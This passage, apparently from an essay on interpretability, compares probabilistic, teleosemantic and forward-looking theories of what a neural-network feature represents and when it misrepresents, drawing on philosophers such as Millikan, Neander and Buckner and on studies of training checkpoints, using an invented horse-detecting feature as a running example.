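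That solution creates another problem, because some states do seem to have either-or contents. Artiga and Sebastián give the example of colour vision. Two surfaces can reflect different mixtures of wavelengths and still produce the same response in the eye, and intuitively the resulting brain state represents both. But if one surface activates that state even slightly more often, Usher's theory implies that the state represents only that surface. Rupert foresaw this problem and allowed an either-or content when two or more kinds cause the term with roughly equal success and all others do substantially worse.

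Mutual information can favor either "horse" or the description that also includes the cows. Including them accounts for about 115 activations that "horse" leaves unexplained, but it also brings in about 85 cows that don't activate the feature. In this example the gain is larger than the loss, so the broader description has higher mutual information with the feature. If the feature responded to cows at night no more often than to empty fields, "horse" would have the higher mutual information.

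The outline wins for a different reason, which is that it screens off the horse. The forward probability of a horse is then also an average, taken over the 90 per cent of horses that show the outline and the 10 per cent that don't:

P(active | horse) = 0.9 × 0.95 + 0.1 × 0.01 = 0.856.

The horse's forward probability is an average of 0.95 and 0.01, so it cannot exceed the outline's, which is 0.95. Better lighting or lower hedges would only raise the horse's probability closer to 0.95.

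The corresponding result for mutual information is the data-processing inequality. The horse affects the feature only through the outline, so knowing about both gives no more information about the feature than knowing about the outline alone. It also gives at least as much as knowing about the horse alone. The outline therefore carries at least as much information about the feature as the horse does. Here the outline carries 0.41 bits and the horse 0.27. The difference of 0.14 bits is how much more someone who already knows whether there is a horse would learn about the feature from the outline.

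Artiga and Sebastián describe what this would mean for the fusiform face area, a brain region that neuroscientists usually take to represent faces. Signals from the eye pass through earlier structures, including the thalamus, and activity in the face area will normally depend more closely on activity in those structures than on faces. So on these theories, the face area would represent another part of the brain. Even if we somehow excluded brain states, it would still represent face-looking things rather than faces.

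Eliasmith has a rule to prevent the first of these results. A state can't represent something if an internal computation links the two and could account for their statistical dependence. In an artificial network, this would exclude the activations of earlier layers but not the outline, which is in the image. Artiga and Sebastián object that the rule also excludes too much, since some brain states do represent other brain states. They add that many people define computations in terms of representations, which would make the rule circular.

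Rupert has a better answer, because neither an outline nor "horse or cow at night" is a natural kind in the ordinary sense. Of the three candidates in the table, only "horse" qualifies, so on his theory the feature represents horses. His theory also needs the restriction to natural kinds to exclude "horse in plain view", which has a forward probability of 0.95 and would otherwise beat "horse" too.

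Artiga and Sebastián reply with a dilemma. If light, outlines and early brain states count as natural kinds, the theory implies that they are represented instead of the horse. If they don't count, no state can represent them, though some states surely do. They think Rupert probably faces the first problem, because he accepts as a natural kind anything that is useful to a successful science, as long as that science doesn't itself appeal to mental content. Outlines might well be useful to a science of vision.

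Heemskerk accepts that a state may share more information with proximal properties than with distal ones. He replies that this counts against maxMI only if content has to explain why the brain came to have the state, whereas he thinks neuroscientists use content to explain how the brain performs a task. But if the task is to recognise horses, getting the answer "horse" requires excluding the horse's outline from the candidate contents. The probabilities can't exclude it, so maxMI has to rely on the system's function to do so.

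### Eight theories and 240 combinations

The failures so far concern one invented feature, and a different set of probabilities might give a better result. Roche and Sober examined this possibility for a family of theories. They began with four rules, each of which can use forward or backward probabilities. For each resulting theory, they asked whether any set of probabilities would make it choose X over Y and "X or Y", or over the earlier and later links in the causal chain.

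| The content is the cause for which | Disjunction problem | Distality problem |
|---|---|---|
| the backward probability is 1 | fails | fails |
| the forward probability is 1 | can solve it | fails |
| activity and cause make each other more probable | can solve it | fails |
| the backward probability is highest | fails | can solve it |
| the forward probability is highest | can solve it | fails |
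| activity raises the cause's probability the most | can solve it | fails |
| the cause raises the probability of activity the most | can solve it | fails |

The table has seven rows for eight theories because two are equivalent. If a horse makes the feature more likely to be active, then the feature's activity makes a horse more likely. Sober, Shapiro and Roche say in *Misrepresentation is not a Problem for Correlational Theories of Meaning* that this third rule obviously allows misrepresentation, because two things can be positively correlated without always occurring together. But every link in a causal chain normally makes the feature more likely to be active, so the rule can't determine which link the feature represents.

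Roche and Sober then combined the seven distinct theories, which gives 120 combinations of two or more joined by "and" and another 120 joined by "or". None of the 240 solves both problems. A theory joined by "and" rejects X whenever any of its parts does. A theory joined by "or" accepts everything that any part accepts, including the unwanted rival. Since each part fails on at least one of the problems, adding parts doesn't help.

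Roche and Sober stress that "can solve it" is a weak verdict, meaning only that some set of probabilities, however strange, gives the right answer. Highest backward probability is the one rule that can solve the distality problem, but it may need strange probabilities to do so. Suppose we add 20,000 scenes to our example, each with a horse completely hidden by a hedge. The feature is active in 1 per cent of these, for reasons that have nothing to do with horses. There are now 1,056 active scenes with a horse and about 1,053 with an outline, so the horse has the higher backward probability. But this is only because horses have become so common that many stray activations happen to occur when one is present.

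Their example for the disjunction problem is also unusual, because the wrong cause makes the state less likely to be active than it is on average. Cows at night instead raise the probability of activity from 0.11 to 0.57. When a wrong cause does this, the third and sixth rules in the table no longer solve the disjunction problem. On the sixth, activity raises the probability of a horse by 0.65 and that of a cow at night by 0.08. No scene contains both, so activity raises the probability of "horse or cow at night" by the sum, 0.73.

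Roche and Sober consider three responses. The first is to weaken the theories so that they state only a sufficient condition for having a certain content, or only a necessary one. A merely sufficient condition can't rule out any rival, so none of the theories solves either problem. If the theories state only necessary conditions, they succeed and fail in the same cases as in the table.

A second response measures the relation between state and cause differently. Philosophers often use "correlation" to mean a high conditional probability, but statisticians use it for a coefficient that compares how often two things occur together with how often they would do so by chance. A theory based on this coefficient can solve the disjunction problem but not the distality problem. The same is true of a theory based on mutual information, which first selects the most informative way of dividing up the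 possibilities and then the member of that division that the state favours most.

The two-step theory does better on our example than the mutual information figures in the earlier table suggest. Dividing the scenes into horses, cows at night and everything else gives 0.312 bits of information about the feature. Merging the two animals into one group gives 0.306 bits, since a coarser division can't give more information than a finer one. The first step therefore separates the horses from the cows, and the second selects the horses. But dividing the scenes by outline gives 0.41 bits, so the theory no longer selects "horse" once outline is included as a candidate.

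Roche and Sober see more promise in the third response, which is to change the measure of how strongly a state supports a cause. One measure that can solve both problems is

P(X | active)² − P(X)².

The measure equals the increase in X's probability multiplied by the sum of the two probabilities, so it gives extra weight to common causes. This can put a distal cause ahead of a rarer proximal one. Roche and Sober don't think the measure is plausible in itself, and they ask why anyone should square the probabilities rather than cube them. The measure also fails when both X and Y make the state more likely to be active, as wrong causes usually do. On the horse feature, it ranks the candidates in the same wrong order as backward probability does. Roche and Sober conclude that no general proof rules out purely probabilistic theories, and they recommend that philosophers keep looking.

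### Bees and droneflies

Artiga and Sebastián's strongest objection concerns a state that is wrong more often than it is right. The dronefly is a harmless insect that predators avoid because they mistake it for a honeybee. Suppose bees and droneflies each activate the predator's "bee" state with a probability of 0.6, and 40 per cent of the insects are bees and 60 per cent are droneflies. Out of 100 insects, 24 bees and 36 droneflies activate the state. Intuitively, the state means "bee" and is wrong in 36 of those 60 cases. But Usher's first condition requires bees to activate the state more reliably than droneflies do, and in this example both activate it equally reliably.

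Droneflies could even come to activate the predator's state more reliably than bees do. When mimics spread, predators have less reason to avoid anything that looks like a bee, so looking like one protects bees less. Bees might then evolve to look less like typical bees, and droneflies would become the more reliable activator. If forward probability determined content, the state would then represent droneflies.

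Artiga and Sebastián also argue that these theories are wrong to make content depend on how common things are, since killing some bees could then change what an animal's state means. The objection seems right for backward probabilities. If nine-tenths of the horses vanished from our example, 23 per cent of the active scenes would contain a horse and 31 per cent a cow at night. If content were fixed by the highest backward probability, it would change from "horse" to "cow at night", although nothing inside the network had changed.

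Forward probabilities don't have this weakness. The feature would still respond to 85.6 per cent of the remaining horses, and killing bees doesn't change how often a bee activates the predator's state. In the dronefly case, Usher's first condition fails because the two forward probabilities are equal, and it would fail however many of each insect there were.

But forward probabilities do depend on the conditions in which we meet a thing. If hedges hid half the horses, the feature would respond to only 48 per cent of them, a smaller share than the 57 per cent of cows at night. Usher suggests using a neutral context, in which conditions that favour one candidate balance those that favour another. He points out that we need only the order of the probabilities, not their exact values. It isn't obvious which pictures or texts would be neutral for an artificial network. The network's training data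 are one natural choice, but researchers often label features using other data.

Rupert seems willing to accept the surprising answer. He discusses females that use a mental state to choose a mate, and suggests that if males of another species activate the state more reliably, perhaps it represents those males. Artiga and Sebastián reply that this would make it hard to understand the females' behaviour and why they have such a state at all. The predator presents the same difficulty, because if its state meant "dronefly", it would be refusing harmless food every time it recognised some.

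Allowing either-or contents, as Rupert does, doesn't solve the problem. Bees and droneflies activate the state equally often, so it would represent "bee or dronefly", and the predator would never be wrong when a dronefly activated it. Artiga and Sebastián conclude that the theory can't distinguish a state with two meanings from a state that has one meaning and is regularly activated by mistake.

A defender could say instead that the state represents the look the two insects share. Artiga and Sebastián think this is plausible at most for simple animals. People can think about bees, not just things that look like bees, even where most of the insects they call bees are droneflies.

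Their case for "bee" depends on the predator avoiding the insect, and on the benefit that explains why predators have the state. A purely probabilistic theory would have to give the same content to the states of two predators with the same table of probabilities, even if one fled from the insects and the other ate them.

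## The cause training selected for: teleosemantic theories

The two predators at the end of the last section have the same table of probabilities, but they have their "bee" states for different reasons. The predator that flees has the state because fleeing from bees saved its ancestors from stings, whereas fleeing from droneflies only made them miss meals. Droneflies may cause most of the state's activations, but only bees help explain why the predator has it. On a teleosemantic theory, the state therefore represents bees and is wrong whenever a dronefly activates it.

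*Teleosemantics!*, an introduction for readers interested in AI safety, summarises the theory as the claim that a symbol means what something has optimised it to reflect accurately. It also points out that mutual information is symmetric, so a map carries as much information about the territory as the territory carries about the map. Yet only the map is about anything, because the mapmaker adjusts it to fit the territory.

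### Functions and malfunctions

A heart pumps blood and makes a thumping noise. Both happen at every beat, so we can't tell which is the heart's function just by observing what hearts do. But pumping helped animals' ancestors survive, which explains why animals still have hearts, while the thumping is a by-product. On this view, an organ's function is its selected effect, the effect for which natural selection favoured organs of that type.

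The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content* (2004) quotes the philosopher Karen Neander's definition of function. An organ's function is to do whatever organs of its type did that helped the animal's ancestors reproduce and led natural selection to favour the genes behind the organ. Many philosophers count only recent selection. A penguin's flippers are not for flying, although natural selection once favoured its ancestors' forelimbs for flight.

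A damaged heart still has the function of pumping, even if it can no longer pump. Its history sets the standard it fails to meet, whatever an observer may want from it. Teleosemantic theories treat misrepresentation as the same kind of failure. If selection favoured a state for being active when horses are present, the state malfunctions when a cow activates it. The standard is purely descriptive and doesn't imply that anyone ought to repair the heart or correct the state.

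Correlation provides no such standard. *Problems of representation II* (Ryder, 2009) describes a thermometer with a small hole in its tube, which reads 10 degrees when the air is at 12. Under Dretske's condition, the reading would mean whatever it guarantees, so it could never be wrong. We call it wrong because we know what thermometers are for. A thermometer gets its purpose from the people who make and use it, but natural selection can give an organ a purpose without anyone intending it.

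A state can also have a function that it seldom performs. Papineau (2016), in *Teleosemantics*, gives the example of vervet monkeys, which have separate alarm calls for leopards, eagles and snakes. Selection could favour the eagle call even if clouds and aeroplanes caused it the vast majority of the time, because an unnecessary glance upwards does a monkey little harm, while missing an eagle may be fatal. The call helped the monkeys only when there was an eagle, so it means "eagle" even if clouds cause it just as reliably, which Usher's theory couldn't allow.

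### The frog

Philosophers who agree on all this still disagree about what the history selects. Their standard example is a frog that snaps its tongue at anything small, dark and moving, which is usually an insect but sometimes a speck of dirt. A state in the frog's brain connects the sight to the snap, and the question is what that state represents.

Ruth Millikan thinks that a representation always stands between a producer, which generates it, and a consumer, which responds to it. In the frog, the visual system is the producer and the mechanism that shoots out the tongue is the consumer. The representation's content is what had to be true on past occasions for the consumer's response to help the frog's ancestors. Snapping helped when there was something to eat, so the representation means roughly "frog food here now" and is false when a speck of dirt triggers it.

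There also had to be oxygen, the insect couldn't be infected, and no crow could be standing nearby. Some interpreters of Millikan exclude the oxygen by counting only conditions that don't normally hold when the state is inactive. Millikan herself argues that nothing reaching the frog's eye carries information about infections or crows, so the frog's visual system can't have the function of signaling them. Critics dispute this argument.

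Papineau states the consumer's side more formally. Suppose a consumer responds to a state *R* with behaviour *B*, and the purpose of *B* is to achieve an end *E*. Then *R* represents the condition *C* under which *B* will achieve *E*. He chooses "flying insect" over "nutrients" as the content of the frog's state. The heart helps to circulate oxygen, but its specific function is to pump, since a lack of oxygen may be due to the lungs. Similarly, the frog's prey-catching system has performed its specific function once it catches an insect, even if the stomach then fails to digest it.

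Neander bases the state's content on the system that produces it. Small, dark, moving things cause the frog's visual system to go into the state, and selection favoured this response because such things were often nutritious. But the visual system isn't sensitive to nutritional value, and selection can't favour a sensitivity that a system never had. So the state means "something small, dark and moving", and a moving speck of dirt makes it true. The state can still be false, as when frogs with a damaged thalamus try to catch an experimenter's hand or their own limbs.

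The pattern of light on the frog's retina also causes the state, so Neander adds a condition to exclude it. The visual system responds to the light as a means of responding to the object, not the other way round, so she takes the content to be the object's visible properties. Some critics question whether this condition fits the rest of her theory.

Paul Pietroski invented a case that makes Millikan's approach look strange. A mutation gives some members of a colour-blind species, the kimu, a state that responds to red and makes them approach red things. At dawn these kimu climb hills to see the sunrise, which happens to take them out of the valley where predators called snorf hunt. The state spreads only because it keeps them away from the snorf. Millikan accepts that it therefore represents the absence of predators, although a kimu might never have seen a snorf. On Neander's theory it represents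 red.

Papineau replies that we may be imagining more than the story contains. If the state only triggers this one form of avoidance, "no predators" seems a reasonable reading. If the kimu also used it to find apples and avoid blood, the content would have to suit all these uses, and it might well be "red". The same should apply to network features. If many later parts of a network use a feature for different purposes, its content on a consumer-based theory has to be a condition that suits them all.

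Suppose the invented horse feature belongs to a denoising network whose later layers restore the picture as a horse when the feature is active. These later layers are the consumer, and their response succeeds when the noisy picture is of a horse, so Millikan and Papineau should label the feature "horse". The earlier layers are the producer. They respond to the animal's visible shape but cannot detect its species, so Neander should label the feature "something horse-shaped". These two labels, and a label for the outline in the image, imply different verdicts.

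| What activates the feature | "Horse" | "Something horse-shaped" | "Horse-like outline in the image" |
|---|---|---|---|
| A horse in plain view | correct | correct | correct |
| A statue of a horse | error | correct | correct |
| A cow that looks like a horse in the dark | error | error | correct |

The cow counts as an error on Neander's theory because darkness disguises its real shape, much as an illusion can make a grey patch look red. Only the statue, then, separates her label from Millikan's. The label "horse" is also less certain than the table suggests, since one could argue that restoring the picture succeeds whenever the clean picture looks as if it shows a horse. Language models raise a similar question about text and the world.

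### From natural selection to gradient descent

Philosophers developed these theories for animals. *Teleosemantics for neural word embeddings*, Umeå University's announcement of a talk about an early method for learning word vectors, says that teleosemantics has since had some success with artificial networks. Wentworth and Petersen adapt the idea for interpretability researchers. In their version, a direction in activation space may represent horses because training optimised it to be active when horses are present, even if the optimisation was imperfect and cows sometimes activate it. To find out what the direction represents, researchers would need to study what training optimised it to respond to, and not just what it responds to now. Wentworth doesn't necessarily think this is the right approach, but he values it as proof that theories of content can deal with misrepresentation.

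The usual method of training is gradient descent. A computer runs the network on some examples and calculates the loss, a number that measures how wrong the outputs are. It then changes every weight slightly in the direction that lowers the loss, and repeats this many thousands of times.

Unlike natural selection, gradient descent usually changes a single network, which doesn't reproduce. Most teleosemanticists already need a broader notion of selection, though, since no gene could have spread by giving people the concept of a toothpick. Papineau suggests that learning selects among an individual's ways of responding and gives a function to those it keeps. Justin Garson goes further and treats as selection any process that retains some items over others, even if nothing reproduces. Gradient descent seems to qualify on Garson's view, because it strengthens the connections that lower the loss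 and weakens others.

The 10,000 scenes show how training could favour "horse" over its rivals. Horse-like outlines appear in 900 scenes with horses, 120 with cows at night and 88 with other things. Suppose that activating the feature lowers the loss by one unit if the scene shows a horse and raises it by one unit if it doesn't. A change that makes the feature respond to one more outline in every hundred then lowers the loss by 9 units on the horse scenes, but raises it by 1.2 on the cow scenes and 0.88 on the others. The loss falls by about 7 units overall, so training makes the change.

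Training strengthens the response to the outline because of the horses, even though cows also trigger it. If the earlier layers could also detect horns, further training would make the feature respond less to cows. As long as they can't, the benefit of responding to horses outweighs the harm of responding to cows, as with the monkeys' false alarms. This is the missing reason to prefer "horse" to a label that predicts the feature's activity better. The outline ranks first on all three probabilistic measures, but on a consumer-based theory it matters only because it usually comes with a horse.

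### Causes that training never separated

The argument depends on the 200 cows at night. Without them, training couldn't distinguish "horse" from "horse or cow at night", just as the detection test couldn't.

| | With cows at night | Without them |
|---|---|---|
| Training scenes | 10,000 | 9,800 |
| Scenes that only one of the two labels fits | 200 | 0 |
| Cows at night that activate the feature | about 115 | 0 |
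| Loss they add | about 115 units | 0 |

The loss is an average over the training examples:

*L* = (1/*N*) Σ ℓ(*i*), summed over examples *i* = 1 to *N*.

This sum depends only on the training set. Compare a network whose feature is active for horses with one whose feature is active for horses or cows at night, and suppose that their later layers are identical. On each of the 9,800 scenes, the feature's activity *aᵢ* is the same in both networks. The loss is therefore the same, and so is ∂*L*/∂*aᵢ*, whose sign indicates whether more activity on that scene would raise or lower the loss, so training does not favor either feature.

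The weights in the earlier layers may still change differently, because the two networks compute the same activity in different ways. One network may also be easier for gradient descent to find. That would help to explain how the feature responds when it first receives a picture of a cow at night, but training can't have favoured that response for lowering the loss, because no picture of a cow at night ever affected the loss.

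Fodor raised a similar problem about the frog. He imagined an environment in which the flies are exactly the small, dark, moving things. Snapping at flies would then help the frog just as much as snapping at small, dark, moving things, so selection can't favour one over the other. Millikan and Neander both have answers that don't rely on counting the frog's successes. Millikan asks which property explains why catching the thing helped, and Neander asks which property the visual system can detect.

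"Horse or cow at night" is a different kind of rival, because the history includes no such cows. Artiga considers the same kind of case in *Beyond Black Dots and Nutritious Things*. If a dragonfly's state represents mosquitoes, Fodor could ask why it doesn't represent "mosquito or pellet", given that no dragonfly met a pellet while the state was evolving. Artiga replies that Fodor might as well have asked about "mosquito or flying pig". Every theory needs a basis for choosing natural properties over gerrymandered ones, so he thinks it unfair to demand a solution from theories of content alone.

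This reply gives "horse" some support even when training contained no cows at night, since only horses explain why the feature exists. But most of the horses the network will process after training weren't in the training data either. We need a standard of similarity to say that selection for responding to the training horses extends to new horses but not to cows, and the loss doesn't provide one. If horses are a natural kind, membership in that kind is the obvious standard, but features for writing styles or patterns in code may not correspond to any natural kind.

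The training data therefore matter to any claim that a feature has made an error. Coffins must appear many times in a large language model's training text, so its "coffee" feature had many chances to increase the loss by being active on them. If it did increase the loss, a teleosemantic theory can count this activity as an error that training failed to remove. When a feature responds oddly to something the network never encountered in training, its history gives much less support for calling the response wrong.

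### Can a single direction have a function?

Gradient descent lowers the loss of the whole network, so it may not give functions to individual directions. A network could recognise every object perfectly using units that each respond to a mix such as "horse, cow at night, submarine or the back leg of a tarantula", as long as later layers combined the units properly. No unit would need to represent horses, even if training had optimised the whole network to recognise them.

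Natural selection also acts on whole animals, yet hearts have functions. Papineau explains this by dividing the body into systems and the systems into parts. A part's specific function is the most immediate effect it is supposed to have at the level where it first appears as a single part. On his account, an edge detector in the visual system represents edges because later stages, which construct whole objects, use its output in ways that suit the presence of edges. A feature in an early layer could likewise have a function through what it provides to later layers.

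The difficulty is that biologists can usually tell where the heart ends and the lungs begin. A layer's activation space has infinitely many directions, and we can ask about any of them how its activity affects the loss. If **h** is the layer's list of activations and **d** is a direction of length one, then moving the activations slightly along **d** changes the loss at the rate

**d** · ∇*L*,

where ∇*L* contains the derivative of the loss with respect to each entry of **h**. This number exists for a direction chosen at random as well as for the horse feature, so it can't by itself show that a direction has a function. We would also need to know that training built the connections to and from this direction because they lowered the loss. An SAE proposes some directions as parts of the network, but a direction can help to reconstruct activations without being a part that training shaped in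 this way.

I think the objection shows that functions depend on first dividing the network correctly, not that directions can't have functions. Teleosemantics also has an advantage over the probabilistic theories, which had trouble excluding the features of untrained networks. Training hasn't selected those features for anything, so on a teleosemantic theory they represent nothing.

### Evidence from checkpoints and training data

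People who label a feature seldom have a record of how training produced that feature. This makes the theory harder to use, but not false. Biologists also work out what organs are for without a full record of their evolution. Researchers have better records for some open language models, because the developers have released the training data and checkpoints, which are copies of the network saved during training.

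Following a feature from one checkpoint to the next is difficult. *How a Bilingual LM Becomes Bilingual* (2025) used a separate SAE for each of six checkpoints, from step 10 to step 988,240. This can show how the kinds of information in a network change, but each SAE has its own dictionary. *Learning to Read Out* (2026) warns that matching features between dictionaries often leads to errors, because SAEs with different random starting points learn partly different features. It instead fits one dictionary to all the checkpoints, so a feature can keep its place in the dictionary as it grows or fades.

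In *Crosscoding Through Time*, Bayazit, Mueller and Bosselut (2025) used a shared dictionary of this kind, called a crosscoder, to study how language models learn to make verbs agree with their subjects. Between 128 million and 4 billion tokens of training, the accuracy of one model, Pythia-1B, on an agreement test rose from about 50 per cent (chance) to over 90 per cent. For each feature, the researchers estimated how much setting it to zero would reduce the model's preference for the correct word over the wrong one. They did this at three checkpoints and calculated each checkpoint's share of the feature's total effect.

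| Label | 1 billion tokens | 4 billion | 286 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| The word piece "-ans" | 0.53 | 0.33 | 0.15 |
| The word piece "man" | 0.52 | 0.01 | 0.46 |
| Plural nouns for people | 0.02 | 0.68 | 0.30 |
| Prepositions | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.99 |

Bayazit and colleagues conclude that features for particular word pieces gradually give way to more general ones. The "man" feature is a real case where the two versions of teleosemantics could support different labels. It is often active on the singular noun, but also on other words such as "manned". Suppose training kept the feature because it helped later layers choose singular verbs. Under a consumer-based theory, the label could then be "the singular noun 'man'", and activity on "manned" would be an error. If the earlier layers can detect only the word piece, Neander's theory would support the label "the word piece 'man'", and activity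 on "manned" would be correct.

The crosscoder results show when the feature affected agreement, but they don't establish that training kept it for that effect. A part can have a useful effect that isn't its function. For example, the heart's thumping helps doctors diagnose disease, but that isn't why we have hearts. The researchers also labeled each feature from the texts that activate it most strongly, so their labels have the same weaknesses as other activation-based labels.

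Retraining a network on altered data comes closer to a test of selection. Chen, Luo and Pan (2026), in *Mechanistic Data Attribution*, did this with induction heads, which are components of a language model that continue repeated patterns. If "A B" has occurred earlier in a text and "A" occurs again, an induction head makes "B" more likely. To find the training samples that helped these heads to form, they estimated each sample's influence as

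influence of *z* = −∇*L*(*z*)ᵀ *H*⁻¹ ∇*f*.

Here *L*(*z*) is the loss on sample *z*, *f* measures how well the head does its job, and *H* is the curvature of the loss. All derivatives are taken with respect to the head's weights only. The result estimates how much *f* would change if the sample counted slightly more in training.

Chen and colleagues then retrained four small Pythia models. Removing the influence of the highest-scoring samples, at most 10 per cent of the total, made the heads form later or more weakly, and repeating those samples made them form sooner. Removing or repeating the same number of random samples made little difference. But the heads eventually reached similar scores whether the researchers removed or repeated the influential samples, and the scores rose noticeably even when they randomly excluded 95 per cent of samples from the updates. Chen and colleagues therefore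 call the formation of these heads a "collective property" of the training data.

On a teleosemantic theory, we would expect this if many different samples reward the same response. The most influential samples included XML, LaTeX and meaningless strings that repeat the same few letters. All of these contain repetition, but they might share other properties, so labelling the samples raises the same problem as labelling a feature. Chen and colleagues partly addressed this by having a language model identify patterns in the influential samples and write code to generate new text with those patterns. This artificial text also made induction heads form sooner in models of several sizes, which is better evidence that the patterns themselves matter than a list of influential samples.

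A similar experiment on the "man" feature could remove the singular noun from the training text but keep words such as "manned", and then do the reverse. If the feature formed only when the noun was present, that would support the consumer-based label. But Chen and colleagues' work on SAE features is preliminary, and they retrained only models with up to 160 million parameters. For models with 1 and 7 billion parameters, they calculated influence without retraining.

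### A network without a history

Even a complete training record would not resolve the objection based on Donald Davidson's Swampman thought experiment. Lightning strikes a swamp, and by coincidence the molecules form an exact duplicate of a human being. Swampman talks and behaves like the original, but he has no evolutionary history and has learned nothing. On the theories of Millikan, Papineau and Neander, his brain states have no functions when he appears, so they represent nothing.

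The corresponding network is one whose random starting weights happen to equal those of a trained network. It would restore the same pictures in the same way, and its horse feature would pass every test that the trained network's does. But no training has selected that feature, so it would have no more content than a feature of any other untrained network. Ordinary copies of a trained network, such as downloaded ones, are not examples, because Davidson's story rules out copying and training produced the copies' weights.

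Millikan and Neander accept that Swampman represents nothing. They argue that our habit of inferring purpose from the appearance of design misleads us when the design is an accident. In another reply, Papineau compares teleosemantics to the discovery that water is H₂O, which we don't refute by imagining some other liquid that behaves like water. He argues that everything that represents in the actual world has a history of selection. He admits that the theory would be false if a Swampman really existed.

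*Teleosemantics & Swampman* distinguishes two senses in which something can be optimised. It is optimised in the historical sense if a process such as evolution or gradient descent optimised it, and in the structural sense if we can predict its features well by assuming that it serves a purpose. Swampman is optimised only in the structural sense. If that is enough for meaning, his thoughts have content, but so does a cloud of gas whose particles briefly happen to spell out "1+1=2".

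Papineau also questions what we would gain by leaving history out. Every actual watch has a designer, and anyone who wants to understand its mechanism has to consider what the parts are for, even if we define a watch as anything portable that shows the time, designed or not. He thinks the same is true of representations, because we couldn't separate important effects from incidental ones without asking about design.

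This argument is weaker for neural networks than for brains. Researchers can read every weight, change any activation and run the network again, so they can learn much about what a feature does without knowing its history. Someone who needs to predict or change the network's behaviour would also want the same label for the accidental duplicate as for the original. This suggests still asking, as Millikan and Papineau do, what makes the consumer's response succeed, but asking it about the network as it is now.

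## The cause that explains what the feature does downstream

Suppose the denoising network receives a picture of a cow at night. If its later layers fill in a mane and a brown coat, as they would for a horse, that is a reason to say that the feature meant "horse" and was wrong. If they instead produce a blur between a brown coat and black-and-white patches, the output is a compromise between the two animals, and "horse or cow at night" describes the feature better. On this view, a feature represents the condition under which the network's use of it makes sense. Consumer-based teleosemantics applies the same idea to the uses that selection favoured in the past, whereas here only the present use counts.

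Some commenters on *Misrepresentation as a Barrier for Interp (Part I)* argued for this view. One proposed that a horse neuron's response to a cow is a mistake if and only if it leads to bad predictions, for example about what a flashlight would reveal. Someone who confidently expects a horse has made a mistake, but not someone who thinks brown fur and black-and-white spots are equally likely. The commenter didn't want to rely on evolved functions, because we can be wrong about things that made no difference to our ancestors' survival, such as whether a light in the sky is a star or a comet.

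Another commenter took the statement that a feature is about the Golden Gate Bridge as shorthand for predictions about experiments, such as how the model would answer a question about the bridge with the feature switched off, or what it would talk about with the feature turned up. Wentworth replied that this was much closer to his own view, and that he and Petersen occasionally argue about it.

Like consumer-based teleosemantics, this view supports the label "horse" over "horse-like outline", because filling in hair and hooves makes no sense if the picture shows a bush with a horse's outline.

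Hedging comes in degrees, though, which makes the test less clear than it seems. Suppose a network is trained to minimise the squared difference between its output and the clean picture. If its input is compatible with several clean pictures, its best output is their average, weighted by how likely each is. In our invented example, the feature is active in 856 scenes with a horse and about 115 with a cow at night. If the later layers received only the information that the scene showed one of these, the best output would be a blend of 88 per cent horse and 12 per cent cow.

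A perfectly calibrated network would hedge in this way over everything that activates the feature, so the feature's content would be a long list of alternatives joined by "or", and the feature would never be wrong. A defender could avoid this by saying that the content is whatever the output mostly suits, but any threshold for "mostly" seems as arbitrary as the ones proposed for Dretske's theory.

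### Content and correction

Another commenter suggested looking at how a state will change. Suppose someone tells a friend that he saw a horse, and the friend replies that it was a cow and that the horns should have told him so. If his "horse" state then stops responding to such cows, its earlier response was an error. Cameron Buckner had already developed a theory of this kind in *A Forward-Looking Theory of Content* (2022). On his theory, a state that currently responds to certain cues in a certain environment represents the property that properly functioning error-correction learning would very probably make it track better, if it changed at all.

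Buckner explains the learning with Gluck and Myers's model of the hippocampus, a small network that predicts its next input from its previous one. It compares the prediction with the actual input and adjusts its weights to reduce the difference. These adjustments separate states that predict different outcomes. Because the network has few internal units, it also tends to merge states that predict the same outcomes. Its states come to track groups of cues that reliably occur together, often because they belong to a natural kind.

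Buckner argues that a network can detect an error without knowing what its states represent, and that future learning doesn't have to affect the present. In Buckner's example, a decoy duck activates an animal's "duck" state, which leads the animal to expect quacking and feathers. When it hears no quacking, it has evidence of an error and may give more weight to quacking in future. It never needs to compare its state with real ducks or with the final result of learning. A correction can also be mistaken, but it will then cause more prediction errors, so content depends on where the corrections are likely to settle.

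When Buckner's three-year-old daughter first saw a tiger, she called it a big kitty. She had never been able to tell cats from tigers, so her state could not have got its content from an earlier period of perfect performance. Buckner says that it nevertheless meant "cat", because she would predictably learn to exclude tigers. On his view, a frog that never learns to stop snapping at pellets has no content of this kind.

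The theory can also suggest experiments. In a 2016 study, Buckner, Thomas Bugnyar and Stephan Reber tested whether ravens represent seeing or only the direction of another animal's gaze. The ravens first learned to look through a peephole to steal food that an experimenter had hidden. Later, they hid their own food near an open peephole while a loudspeaker played the sounds of another raven. They behaved as they did when another raven was watching, although they could not see another bird or its gaze. Buckner concludes that the ravens' state had represented seeing all along, since they could connect it to a new cue, but some sceptics remain unconvinced.

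Buckner assigns these contents to whole animals, not to their parts, so applying his theory to network features means extending it. He also excludes learning from labels that someone else supplies, because the labeller would then be supplying what the theory is supposed to explain. Language models are better candidates than networks trained on such labels because they learn by predicting text. Their weights usually stay fixed after training, but we can still ask how further training would change them.

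Suppose we kept training the network that has the horse feature on many pictures of cows at night. If the earlier layers could learn to detect horns, the feature would probably stop responding to the cows, so it already means "horse". If they could never learn this, Buckner would give the feature a more modest content, such as "horse-looking thing", because he doesn't assign contents that go beyond what a system could learn to distinguish.

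This approach can determine what a feature represents even if the original training contained no cows at night. It also assigns an accidental duplicate of a trained network the same contents as the original, as long as we can define properly functioning learning without appealing to history.

But the verdict depends on what the further training would be. An animal's environment largely determines what it will learn next, whereas developers choose a network's training data. If they trained the network to detect large animals on roads, the feature might keep responding to cows. The feature's current content would then depend on which dataset the developers were likely to use next.

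### Harding's three tests

Jacqueline Harding (2023), in *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing*, proposes tests that researchers can apply to a language model as it is. A pattern of activations represents a property if it meets three criteria:

- **Information:** the activations carry information about the property.
- **Use:** the model uses this information to perform its task.
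- **Misrepresentation:** the activations could, at least in principle, misrepresent the property.

Harding imagines that BERT wrongly classifies "John danced waltzes across the room" as ungrammatical, and that a researcher suggests BERT misrepresented "waltzes" as a verb. To check this explanation, we need to know what it would mean for BERT to represent a word's part of speech, and to misrepresent it.

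The information test uses a probe, a small classifier trained to predict the property from the activations. The activations pass if the probe predicts the property well on inputs it wasn't trained on.

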